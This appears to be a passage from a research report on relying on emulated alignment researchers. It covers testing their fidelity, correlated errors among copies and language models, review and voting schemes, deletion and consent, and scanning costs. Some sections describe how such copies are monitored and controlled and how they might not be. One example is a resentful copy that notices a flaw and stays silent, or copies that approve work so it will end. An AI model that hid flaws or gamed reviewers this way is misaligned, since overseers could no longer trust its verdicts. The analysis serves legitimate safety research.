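The ratio can also overrate a copy, giving it a score above 1 because it lacks the original's doubts. Suppose the original would call a certain kind of argument valid 80% of the time and invalid 20%, depending on her mood. She agrees with herself on 68% of repeats (0.8² + 0.2²). A copy that always calls such arguments valid agrees with her 80% of the time, so it scores 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68).

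For this reason Brunet would compare a copy with the range of responses the person might have given, never with one recorded answer. He thinks the best possible copy diverges from the original "as the original would have diverged from itself". To measure this, the team needs the original to answer at least some of the questions several times. It should then compare how often she and the copy change their answers, as well as what they usually conclude.

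Park and colleagues also found a gap between opinions and behaviour. Their participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices differed by 0.21 on average when they played again. The copies based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). The copies' choices were also closer to those that would maximise earnings than the real people's were. Similarly, a copy might accurately report what the original thinks a careful researcher should do after finding a flaw, but not do it itself.

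### Later studies of digital twins

Several researchers have found weaker results than Park and colleagues did with language-model copies of people, which are often called "digital twins". Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20 on average.

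The people in that study came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset whose participants reproduced their own answers with 81.72% accuracy. Earlier tests on it looked encouraging because the twins reached about 88% of that figure. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explained why such a score can mislead. In their reconstruction, the twins reached 89.0% of people's own accuracy, but a predictor that ignored the individual and gave everyone the average answer to each question reached 92.6%.

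Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted the average answer to each question and tested how well the twins predicted what remained. The twins accounted for 5.28% of the variation in people's departures from the average. About 61% of that variation persisted when people answered again, so most of what the twins missed was real differences rather than noise. Most of this stable variation was in how a particular person responds to a particular question, and little came from some people giving higher answers overall. The twins recovered only about a tenth of the question-specific part. Training the models on human answers lowered that share, even though in one dataset it made their answers vary almost as much as people's do.

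*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from reconstructed behavioural studies. Twins can reproduce the average effect of an experiment while revealing little about which people differ from the average. The paper notes that shuffling a set of predictions among the participants would not change the average.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users, after reading their posts. The posts did not consistently help. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait's range and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. The study used older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so it is weak evidence about the best current ones. But if the tendency towards middling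 answers persists, it would matter for emulated researchers, because a team would choose a researcher to copy for her unusual judgement.

Park and colleagues' best copies did distinguish individuals. They agreed with the person on 73% of answers and with a generic simulation on 64%. The questions probably explain part of the difference from the other studies. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about 10% of the scored questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about another 40%. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that twins captured far more of what was distinctive about people's answers on policy questions than on other questions. So a twin seems to do best when the person has already revealed something close to the answer, which a researcher won't have done for a new alignment method.

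The scores of these copies show how the team should score an emulation, but they don't predict how faithful one would be, because the copies are all simulations. The team could ask thirty other alignment researchers to review the same papers, then test whether the emulation predicts how the original's verdicts differ from the group's average. If modellers filled gaps in the scan with average values, and this made the emulation more like a typical researcher, the test could reveal the change when a simple agreement score did not.

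### How many questions are enough

Some research questions have answers that the testers know, such as whether a proof contains a particular error. These questions are gradable, so the team can count the copy's mistakes without asking what the original would have said. If the copy gets each question wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in *n* questions is

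1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Number of questions | Copy that errs 0.1% of the time | Copy that errs 0.25% of the time | Copy that errs 0.5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 600 | 45% | 78% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With 600 questions, a copy that errs 0.5% of the time will almost certainly make at least one error. But a copy that errs a fifth as often will also make one nearly half the time, so the team cannot tell from a single error which copy it has. The middle column is for the copy that caught half its mistakes in the 200-decision model, which left errors in 0.25% of its decisions. That copy would get through 600 questions without an error 22% of the time.

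After *n* answers with no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the copy's error rate is below about 3/*n*. Getting that limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error, or about 4,700 if the copy makes one mistake. Telling a copy with a 0.1% error rate from one with a 0.5% error rate takes fewer questions. If the team asks 2,000 and allows up to four errors, the better copy passes 95% of the time and the worse one 3%.

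The team can return the copy to the same saved state before each question, so it neither tires nor learns from earlier questions. If a question takes a person half an hour, a copy running at 100 times human speed could answer 3,000 of them in 15 hours. Writing the questions would probably take far longer, because they have to be new to the original, hard enough to resemble research and varied enough to count as separate tests. If the 3,000 questions are variations on 100 problems, and the copy tends to get all the versions of a problem right or all of them wrong, a perfect score counts as only about 100 independent correct answers and limits the error rate only to 3%.

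Questions without known answers are scarcer still, because the original has to review each paper herself, some of them twice. Suppose she reviews 200 papers twice and agrees with herself on 85% of them, while the copy agrees with her on 80%. The copy's fidelity is 80/85, or 0.94. But if we treat the two percentages as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.03. The reviews might take her a year, and the team still could not tell an excellent copy from one that falls well short.

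### How poor judgement can pass the tests

Gradable questions also leave out part of a researcher's job. *Into the Unknown* (2026) set AI agents open scientific problems, then had the resulting papers judged both by scientists and against checklists written before the scientists saw any of the papers. The checklist results matched the scientists' judgements in all 41 cases about whether a paper had followed the direction it was given. Most of the criticisms the checklists missed called for subjective evaluation, such as one scientist's complaint that a paper did not lead the reader through its findings. A copy could meet every condition the testers wrote down and still have lost the person's ability to notice problems they hadn't listed.

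Neurologists have seen that living people can lose much of their judgement through brain injury or lack of sleep and still keep their test scores. Such cases are only analogies for copying defects, and they can't show how common those defects would be.

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had been a successful accountant. Surgeons had removed a tumour, along with parts of the frontal lobes above his eyes. After the operation he scored well above average on intelligence tests and passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is in Linssen and Koene's battery. Yet he put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs and two marriages. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving past each place to see how busy it was.

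It took nine years for Damasio and his colleagues, led by Antoine Bechara, to publish a laboratory test that detected the problem. In the test, now called the Iowa gambling task, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but contain penalties so large that players lose money over time. The other two pay $50 a card and leave players with a net gain. Healthy people gradually switch to the $50 decks, but EVR and patients with similar injuries kept returning to the losing ones. Researchers have since questioned how reliably the task measures decision-making in general, so passing it would be only modest evidence that a copy is faithful.

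Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991) studied three people with frontal-lobe injuries who had high intelligence scores and mostly did well on standard tests, but could not organise their daily lives. The researchers suspected that standard tests were too structured, because the examiner decides what to do next and when to stop. They sent the patients to a shopping street with a list of errands and some simple rules. In another test, the patients had fifteen minutes to divide among six tasks, too little time to finish them all. The patients did badly on both tests, leaving errands undone, breaking rules and spending too long on some tasks while neglecting others.

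The equivalent for an emulated researcher would be several months of research, with more promising ideas than it could pursue and nobody telling it when to move on. Testers would watch how it divides its time, whether it abandons failing ideas and when it decides to stop checking. They could base the problem on a result that looked sound for years before someone found a flaw, provided the original researcher had never heard of the flaw. Each test would take months of the copy's time and yield one observation, so the team could hardly run 3,000 of them.

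The copy's own sense of how well it is doing won't make up for the shortage. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) restricted healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. Those allowed six hours or less got steadily worse at tests of attention and memory, until some were doing as badly as people who had not slept for two nights. But they rated their sleepiness as rising at first and then barely changing, so that by the end they felt only slightly sleepy even though their performance was at its worst.

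The researchers caught the decline by repeating a dull test throughout each day, in which participants pressed a button whenever a signal appeared. Similar tests, given regularly to a working copy, might catch failing attention early, but they would be less likely to catch a defect like EVR's. He scored well on tests, and his colleagues and family noticed his poor judgement because he lost his job and his marriage and went bankrupt. A copy that only writes reports would not show such signs.

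## Organising research when fidelity is uncertain

Even if the copy has passed every test the team could run, its error rate could still be several times the original's, and its judgement could be damaged in a way no test detected. If the team goes ahead, it should arrange the work so that an undetected defect does limited harm.

### Starting with work that others can check

The safest tasks to start with are checkable ones, whose results others can verify with much less work than it would take to produce them. Formal proofs are the clearest case. A proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own language) will reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so the copy's fidelity hardly matters. People still have to make sure that the theorem means what they think it means, because a valid proof can be of the wrong theorem.

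Objections are also easier to check than approvals. If the copy reports that a monitoring tool fails on a certain input, its colleagues can run the tool on that input, but if it reports that it searched for failures and found none, they would have to repeat the search. The team can therefore use a copy's objections long before its approvals.

Checking the copies' work could require many people even if it takes far less effort than producing it. If a hundred fast copies do 10,000 researcher-years of work in a year, and checking takes 1% of the effort of producing it, the checking would occupy 100 people full-time. If it takes 10%, it would need 1,000 people, more than the whole technical field had in 2025.

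This weakens one of the main arguments for speed. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon imagined a project four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the nuclear bomb. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures, but the project's living reviewers would still have only four years to check the work. They could read a random sample, plus every step that the final conclusion depends on, and the team could slow the copies down when the queue gets too long.

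Reviewers should not know who wrote the reports they read. People tend to judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. In two experiments, researchers presented participants with one of their own earlier arguments as somebody else's, and more than half of those who didn't recognise it as their own rejected it. So a second copy may criticise the first copy's report more freely if the team mixes it with other people's reports and removes the names. If some future scanning method left the original researcher alive, she could review the work too. She would be unusually good at noticing reasoning unlike her own, but more likely than other reviewers to miss mistakes she would have made herself.

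### Short runs from a tested state

The test results apply to one saved state of the copy, and become less informative as the copy runs and its mind changes. The team can limit this drift by running the copy briefly, keeping what it wrote, and restarting it from the tested state. But the restarted copy has forgotten everything it learned during the run. Notes preserve only some of what it learned, and splitting a long problem into short pieces may not work for the hardest research.

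Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested a compromise in which a copy first learns what the task requires, the team saves a new snapshot of it, and fresh copies of that snapshot do the short subtasks. The snapshot needs its own tests, though, because the learning might have changed more than the copy's knowledge. The full test of 3,000 questions would take 1,500 hours of a copy's time, or about two months of continuous running. The team could reasonably run it after each subjective year, but would need a shorter test in between.

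Copying makes the retests easier. The team can duplicate the copy, test one duplicate and let the other keep working. The working copy never sees the questions, so the team can use them again the following year. If the tested duplicate fails, the team restores the last saved state that passed. At 100 times human speed, losing a subjective year of work would set the project back by less than four days.

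Every restarted copy begins with the same opinions and in the same mood, so the copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Running more copies does little to correct them.

### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose three reviewers each judge a method wrongly 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

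Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one person, and there is a 5% chance that they all have a defect that leads them to the same wrong answer. The majority is then wrong

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7%

of the time. More copies bring this closer to 5%, but never below it.

| Number of reviewers | Majority wrong, if all errors are independent | Majority wrong, with a 5% chance of a shared defect |
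| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.03% |

A stricter voting rule doesn't solve the problem either. If all three copies must approve a method and their errors are independent, they will approve only 0.1% of unsafe methods, but they will also reject 27% of sound ones. If the copies might also share a defect that makes them approve everything, the expected share of unsafe methods approved rises to 5.1%. If half of all proposed methods are unsafe, a unanimously approved method has about a one in 700 chance of being unsafe when errors are independent, and about a one in 16 chance when the shared defect is possible.

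The 5% is an assumption, but there is good evidence that one person's errors are hard to average away. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses from three competitions at Dutch casinos, in which visitors estimated the number of objects in a large container, many of them several times. Averaging one person's guesses removed random noise but left that person's own bias, which varied between people about twice as much as the noise varied within a person. Excluding improvement over time, even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would have been worth only about one and a half guesses from different people.

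Copies restarted from one state are a lot like one person guessing repeatedly, although guessing how many pearls are in a giant champagne glass is very different from alignment research. The study also suggests a drawback to keeping runs short. The correlation between a person's two guesses was above 0.8 when they were made at the same time but about 0.5 when they were made several weeks apart, and averaging helped more after the longer gap. Copies that had worked apart for a few subjective months might similarly become better checks on each other, though they would also have had longer to drift.

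Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them may not correct an error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were accurate or shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Emulations of one researcher would probably make even more similar errors, because they would be copies of the same person, while these models are not copies of each other.

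### Copying different people in different ways

The team can reduce shared error by copying several people. The majority of nine copies of one researcher would be wrong 5.1% of the time. Suppose the team instead makes three copies of each of three researchers, takes a majority vote within each researcher's trio, and then takes the majority of the three verdicts. If each trio has an independent 5% chance of a shared defect, the final verdict is wrong 1.7% of the time.

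This depends on the defects being independent. If the team used the same microscopes, rules for neurons and simulator for everyone, one mistake could affect all nine copies. If 2 of the 5 percentage points come from shared mistakes, adding more originals can't bring the error below 2%. The team would need a second method of scanning or modelling to do that. It would be cheaper to have two groups write simulators independently and run the same scan on both, which would expose mistakes in the software but not gaps in the scan.

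*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, found that majority votes were most accurate when they combined frontier models with open-weight ones (models whose weights anyone can download). It also proposed giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors tend to coincide. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes how to choose how many votes to require when errors coincide and wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. An emulation project could use both ideas, but it would need many questions with known answers to measure how often its copies err on the same questions.

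Different people can also err in the same direction. In the 2015 casino competition, the geometric mean of about 162,000 people's guesses was 86% too high, and about half of the individual guesses were at least as accurate as that average. This is another reason to choose originals who disagree, especially about how hard alignment is.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman was interested in how copying would change cooperation between emulations. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

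Such a group would start from a single saved state of one emulation. Testers would question copies, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly until they understood the copies' loyalties. Every later copy would begin with the same loyalties. Experience might change them, so each copy would agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by a fresh one. The group could therefore have any number of members with the same aims, and could keep those aims for as long as it kept the saved state.

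The arrangement would also be productive. People's work varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so the group could save a member's state when she is at her best and start every short task from it. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the ones that did best, and repeat this with them.

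Shulman thought some people would accept these terms. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Somebody who cares mainly about psychological similarity might think that being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before is no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. As Shulman pointed out, the survey question was about a single successor, so the result is weaker evidence of philosophers' views on copies that exist side by side.

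He thought a government could use the method to make a dictatorship permanent, by staffing its army and police with copies of one loyal person. But two states that distrusted each other could also use it to enforce a treaty, with joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Messages would be short and public, to prevent secret codes, and each inspector would have an independent way to raise the alarm. That design would suit a research project too. Copies of different researchers could review the same method, each with a private line to living colleagues that the other copies could not block.

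Hanson criticised the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He doubted that a mind's values are separate from the rest of it, like a small file. He also argued that a project would innovate less if it allowed only short-lived copies of one central emulation, because copies that adapt to different tasks cannot easily merge what they have learned. Since evolution has long shaped people to work in loyal teams, he suspected that making them still more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

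Shared aims would make the copies unlikely to plot against the team or hide results from each other, but would not make them right about alignment. If the team keeps only the states that readily accept its terms, it may also lose independent critics. Suppose half of the researcher's saved states are critical and find 80% of the flaws in a paper, while the other half are agreeable and find 60%. The team proposes deletion after an hour, and half of the critical states refuse, compared with a tenth of the agreeable ones. Most of the states the team keeps would then be agreeable.

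If the team keeps only those that accept, the average share of flaws found falls from 70% to 67%, a drop nobody would notice. But if it retrains the ones it kept and repeats the selection with the same refusal rates, after five rounds only 5% of the states are critical and the average is 61%. The remaining copies would also agree with one another more often, which the team might mistake for progress.

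Being critical and being dutiful may be less closely linked than this, since some people are very much both. The team can check by testing how well the copies find flaws before and after each selection. It should also end every run at a time fixed in advance, whatever the copy concludes, so that no copy can shorten or prolong its existence by agreeing.

### Consent, deletion and isolation

According to the Foresight Institute, the philosopher Robert Long described emulations as an easy case in debates about AI welfare because they are so similar to people. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) explores the implications through a fictional emulation called Emma. Her makers erase her memories, trick her into thinking she has escaped, and edit her until she wants what they want. The paper lists ten ways in which they plausibly wrong her, including destroying copies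 of her, deceiving her, confining her and exploiting her labour.

Bradley and Saad think that even people who doubt an emulation can be wronged should put the chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's at 1% or more, and that a 1% chance is enough to require a justification. At 1%, 10,000 subjective years of work would count, in expectation, as 100 years of a person's life.

Emma's makers could not get her informed consent, because they had to shape her mind before she could give it and deceive her afterwards. By contrast, the original of an emulated researcher can read the full terms before the scan, and the copy will remember agreeing to them. Hanson noted that emulations could also agree to the terms of their copies' lives before making the copies. But Bradley and Saad also ask how anyone would know that consent had lasted, and copying makes this harder to know. If the team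 saves the copy just after it agrees, every restart will begin with a copy that has just agreed, so a thousand such agreements should count as only one. The team should therefore ask again late in a run, when the copy knows what the work is like, and treat a refusal as applying to every copy from the same state.

If psychological similarity is what matters for survival, deleting a copy is worse the longer it has run. Ending a one-hour copy loses an hour of memories, while ending a copy after ten subjective years could be close to killing someone. On this view, short runs look morally better as well as safer. But if each copy is a separate person, a thousand short runs could be a thousand deaths. Storing the copies instead of deleting them would help only partly. Bradley and Saad ask when a developer should make a backup, and what would guarantee that nobody destroyed it later.

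Isolating copies from each other is useful in research because copies that talk can persuade each other of the same mistake, but the isolation need not be permanent. The team can keep reviewers apart until each has submitted a verdict and then let them argue. It can also run copies at human speed for part of the time so that they can talk normally with living friends. These measures would make the confinement less harsh and the copies less likely to lose touch with ordinary human opinion. They would not satisfy Bradley and Saad, who argue that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however much freedom she has inside the prison.

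Deceiving the copy also creates a practical problem. Testers would like to mix deliberately flawed methods in with the real ones to see whether the copy catches them. If it finds out, it may treat the next real method as another exercise. Before the scan, the original researcher could agree to unannounced tests, provided the team promised never to lie about whether the copy is allowed to stop or what will happen to it afterwards.

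### Would an unhappy copy do reliable work?

Unhappy people can do excellent work. Andrei Tupolev and his fellow prisoners designed the Tu-2 bomber while Stalin's secret police held them. But their jailers could check the result by flying the plane, and the team can't check a safety verdict that way. A distressed copy might approve the method because it wanted the work to end, and a resentful one might notice a flaw and keep quiet.

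Editing a copy to make it content would make the original person's record a poorer guide to the copy, and might remove only the signs of distress. Bradley and Saad note that Emma's makers have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, whether or not they prevent the suffering itself. It would be better to give the copies decent conditions, the right to stop without penalty, and an advocate who does not answer to the research team. If a copy shows lasting distress, the team should end or pause the run and ignore any approval the copy gave, though its objections are still worth checking.

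Bradley and Saad give two reasons to doubt that fear of a catastrophe excuses harsher treatment. People have often harmed outsiders to benefit their own group, and companies that excuse themselves by pointing to less scrupulous rivals help create the race they fear. The excuse is stronger for a project whose whole purpose is to prevent disaster, but even then it could justify only treatment that made the emulation's answers more trustworthy. Fear and resentment would probably make them less trustworthy. Salamon thought moral objections might prevent people from using emulations in such tightly controlled roles at all.

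### What a copy may be relied on to do

No one has published a standard for how much to rely on an emulated researcher, so the rule below is this report's own synthesis. To qualify for a level, a copy must also meet the conditions for all the levels above it in the table.

| Evidence about the copy | What the team may rely on it to do | What others must still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It runs and talks like the original | Nothing; its ideas are only suggestions | Test it |
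| It passes tests of memory and reasoning, and its answers do not depend on simulator settings | Checkable tasks, such as formal proofs, code and searches for counterexamples | Verify every result |
| On sealed papers it finds known flaws about as often as the original did, and its reviews resemble hers more than other researchers' | Raise objections that the team must answer before going ahead | Check the objections, and give its approvals no weight |
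| It manages open-ended projects lasting months, knows when to stop, and passes again after each long run | Choose its own lines of research within a fixed budget | Review a sample of the work and every step that matters to the conclusion |
| Copies of several people who disagree, made by different methods, have each reached the previous level and give the same verdict separately | Provide an approval that counts as evidence of safety | Follow the main argument themselves, run whatever experiments they can, and make the final decision |

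A copy's level applies only to a particular saved state and the software that runs it. If the team changes the software, or runs the copy for longer than the tests covered, the copy returns to checkable tasks until it passes the tests again. A copy's approval alone never justifies releasing an AI system if a mistake would be irreversible, whatever the copy's level.

Suppose a team has one well-tested copy, which reports after several subjective years that a method is safe. Under this rule, the team does not yet have grounds to use the method. It can ask the copy to turn as much of its argument as possible into proofs and experiments that others can check. The team can then give the method to copies of people who expected it to fail, without telling them the first copy's verdict.

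## What more fidelity costs, and what cheaper copies risk

A team that doubts its copy can keep testing it or try to make a better one. A better copy would require imaging more of the brain's chemistry, measuring how neurons change over days, and running a more detailed model. This would cost so much that several researchers have proposed cheaper kinds of copy, but these would give the team less reason to trust the result.

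### The price of a scan

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser asked davidad to multiply out the numbers behind his $100 billion figure for microscopes. Davidad had not done this calculation before, but the result was close to $100 billion.

The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Under davidad's plan, technicians would swell the tissue 11 times in each dimension. That multiplies its volume by 11³, or 1,331, and brings it to about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope, which lights up one thin plane of a sample at a time, can image about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second. The whole brain would therefore take

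1.9 ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds

Finishing in ten years (about 3 × 10⁸ seconds) would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, not counting research, staff or running costs.

Mass production would lower the price. One participant assumed that each doubling of output cuts the unit price by 20%, so that after 19 doublings the last microscope costs 1.4% of the first one's price. That is too optimistic if the starting price is $200,000, because manufacturers have sold such microscopes for years and have already been through the early doublings. If they have made 1,000 so far, about nine doublings remain, and the last microscope would cost about 13% of today's price, which would still save most of the money.

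davidad then costed a scan with X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense beams. X-rays pass deep into tissue, so the machine can image a thick block at once. At present this takes about 600 seconds per cubic millimetre. davidad assumed that further research would make it ten times faster, which gives roughly 3,000 years of work for a single beamline. To finish in ten years, a project would need 300 beamlines at $10 million each, or $3 billion in all. Without the assumed speed-up it would need about $30 billion, still a quarter of the price of the microscopes.

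The X-ray scan is cheaper partly because it shows less. A light microscope can tell fluorescent tags apart by their colours. A synchrotron beam has a single wavelength, and the detector records only how much of it gets through the tissue, so the scan can distinguish very few tags. It would reveal the size and shape of each synapse but almost nothing about its receptors, details that davidad thinks a faithful copy needs. The cheap scan would therefore be enough only if a synapse's size predicted its receptors.

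Logan Collins, who presented the X-ray method at the 2023 Oxford workshop, wrote in the comments that he had since improved his plan for imaging a human brain in one year. With elevenfold expansion, each pixel would cover 27 nanometres of the original tissue, much closer to the resolution software needs to trace a neuron. davidad suspected that an earlier version of Collins's estimate had combined too many hoped-for improvements. But finer resolution does not help the beam distinguish receptors.

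### Newer estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues report in their summary that the cost of mapping one neuron's connections has fallen from about $16,000 in 1986 and is heading towards $1 by 2030. At $1 a neuron, a human connectome would cost $86 billion, close to the $100 billion they budget for one. They put a mouse connectome at $1 billion.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* contains newer estimates for scanning. Its author relied mainly on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues and wrote it with the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The figures are rough because Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain much of the arithmetic.

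| Method | Estimate | Instrument-years for a human brain | Cost of instruments | Receptor types it can tell apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light-sheet microscopes, expanded tissue | davidad, 2023 | 6 million | $120 billion | Dozens, if the tagging works |
| Synchrotron X-rays, expanded tissue | davidad, 2023 | 3,000 | $3 billion | Very few |
| Electron microscopes | 2026 memo | 190,000 | About $100 billion | One or two per section |
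| Expansion microscopy as tested so far | 2026 memo | 900,000 | Not given | Four to six per pass |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 2026 memo | 16,000 | About $4 billion | Four to six per pass, up to 20 over several passes |

The last row describes a machine that nobody has built, so its price, a thirtieth of davidad's earlier estimate, doesn't show that costs have fallen. Researchers have prepared tissue well enough to resolve synapses, and imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of it took 6.5 hours. Other researchers have a microscope that collects data 56 times faster, but without enough resolution to trace every neuron. The memo's estimate depends on somebody combining the two.

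The $4 billion also covers only one pass over the tissue. Technicians would have to stain and image everything four times to see 20 kinds of protein at five per pass. They could keep the same microscopes running for four years or buy four times as many. davidad guessed that at least dozens of proteins matter, so a chemically detailed scan might cost several times more again.

Both davidad and the memo's author also assume that software will do nearly all the tracing. In the cubic millimetre of human brain that researchers have mapped, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Even at $10 an hour, this would cost $3 trillion, far more than the microscopes. A project will therefore have to accept whatever mistakes its software leaves in the map.

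### Measuring how neurons change

A scan captures the brain at one moment. A copy that can learn also needs rules for how its synapses change, and the memo's author considers these rules the most uncertain part of the project.

Researchers could find the rules by growing human neurons in a dish, stimulating them, fixing them chemically after a set time and examining the molecules inside. The procedure kills the neuron, so each measurement shows only one moment of the change. A measurement might cost $30 to $100. A million would cost around $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, possibly more than the scan. It isn't clear whether a project would need closer to a million measurements or 100 million. Researchers worked out simple timing rules for one type of synapse from a few hundred recordings, but they have never worked out the full rules for any type of neuron,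 and the human brain has hundreds of types.

A project might need to do most of this work only once. If people differ mainly in their wiring, the same rules, perhaps with small corrections, would work for everyone it copied.

But small errors in the rules may matter a lot. Antidepressants alter people's emotional responses, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, although neither changes the wiring. By contrast, people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The memo infers that a copy with slightly wrong rules would be like the original after years on a drug, recognisable but with a different temperament and way of learning. A team that saved money on these rules would therefore be cutting back on what an emulated researcher needs most.

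### The price of running a copy

According to the memo, a fairly detailed human emulation would need about 200,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for arithmetic alone. Better programming should reduce this number. A simple program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, but most neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a more efficient program would update a synapse only when a spike reached it. Memory then becomes the main limit, because the chips have to hold the state of 170 trillion synapses. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips, at about $40,000 an hour.

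In 2023, a commenter on the dialogue guessed 1.2 million chips of an older type, costing $30 billion, by multiplying GPT-4's requirements by several rough factors. The memo's estimate is more careful, but much of its saving comes from methods nobody has tried across so many chips.

The copy would also be slower than advocates hope. The computer must update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of the copy's time, and all the chips must finish one step before they begin the next. At five times human speed, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds, and updating the neurons takes 11 of those. At ten times human speed, each step has only 10 microseconds, which is too few. Spreading the copy over more chips would cost more and help only up to a point. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to cross the network and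 come back.

This greatly reduces how much work a team could expect from emulated researchers. A hundred copies at 100 times human speed would do 10,000 researcher-years of work in a year. At five times human speed they would do 500, slightly less than the roughly 600 technical AI safety researchers did in 2025. They would also occupy two million chips and cost about $35 billion a year to run. By the memo's estimate, an hour of a copy's work costs 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. A team might still pay that if the original was one of very few people who could do the work, but it couldn't afford to use copies for tasks that others could do.

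More biological detail would require still more computing. A model that calculates voltages separately in different parts of each neuron can take about 100 times as much computing as one that treats each neuron as a point.

### When emulation might arrive

Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. In an essay for Asimov Press, Max Schons, a co-author of the survey, wrote that if one of these small emulations succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. That is less than the survey's figure for a human connectome alone, so he presumably expects the cost of mapping to fall well below $1 a neuron. He warned that costs could easily be ten times higher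 and that the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports an older forecast by Sandberg, whose median date for the technology was 2064.

According to the memo, even Schons's date of the late 2040s is for emulating a generic human brain with fixed synapses. A copy of a particular researcher that could still learn would take longer. The memo forecasts artificial general intelligence within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so emulation would almost certainly come afterwards.

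Superintelligent AI could speed up emulation, but it couldn't make neurons mature faster. The memo's author estimates that it would take 3 to 12 months to learn the rules by which neurons change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. Most of this has to happen in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The author thinks six months might be possible if everything worked the first time, but that more than a year is more likely. A careful project might also test the method on monkeys before scanning a human.

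If these estimates are roughly right, emulated researchers would start work after the most urgent decisions about superintelligent AI had been made. The memo's author concludes that the emulations would probably not matter much. AI systems would do most intellectual work more cheaply, and the author doubts that the copies would be more trustworthy, since even a perfect copy would live in circumstances no human has ever faced.

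The exception is a world in which governments agree to halt AI development and the halt lasts long enough for emulation to catch up. To estimate what an early investment would be worth in that world, the memo's author supposes that the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, that emulation takes *T* months, and that the investment saves Δ months. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is then about

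*h*Δe^(−*hT*)

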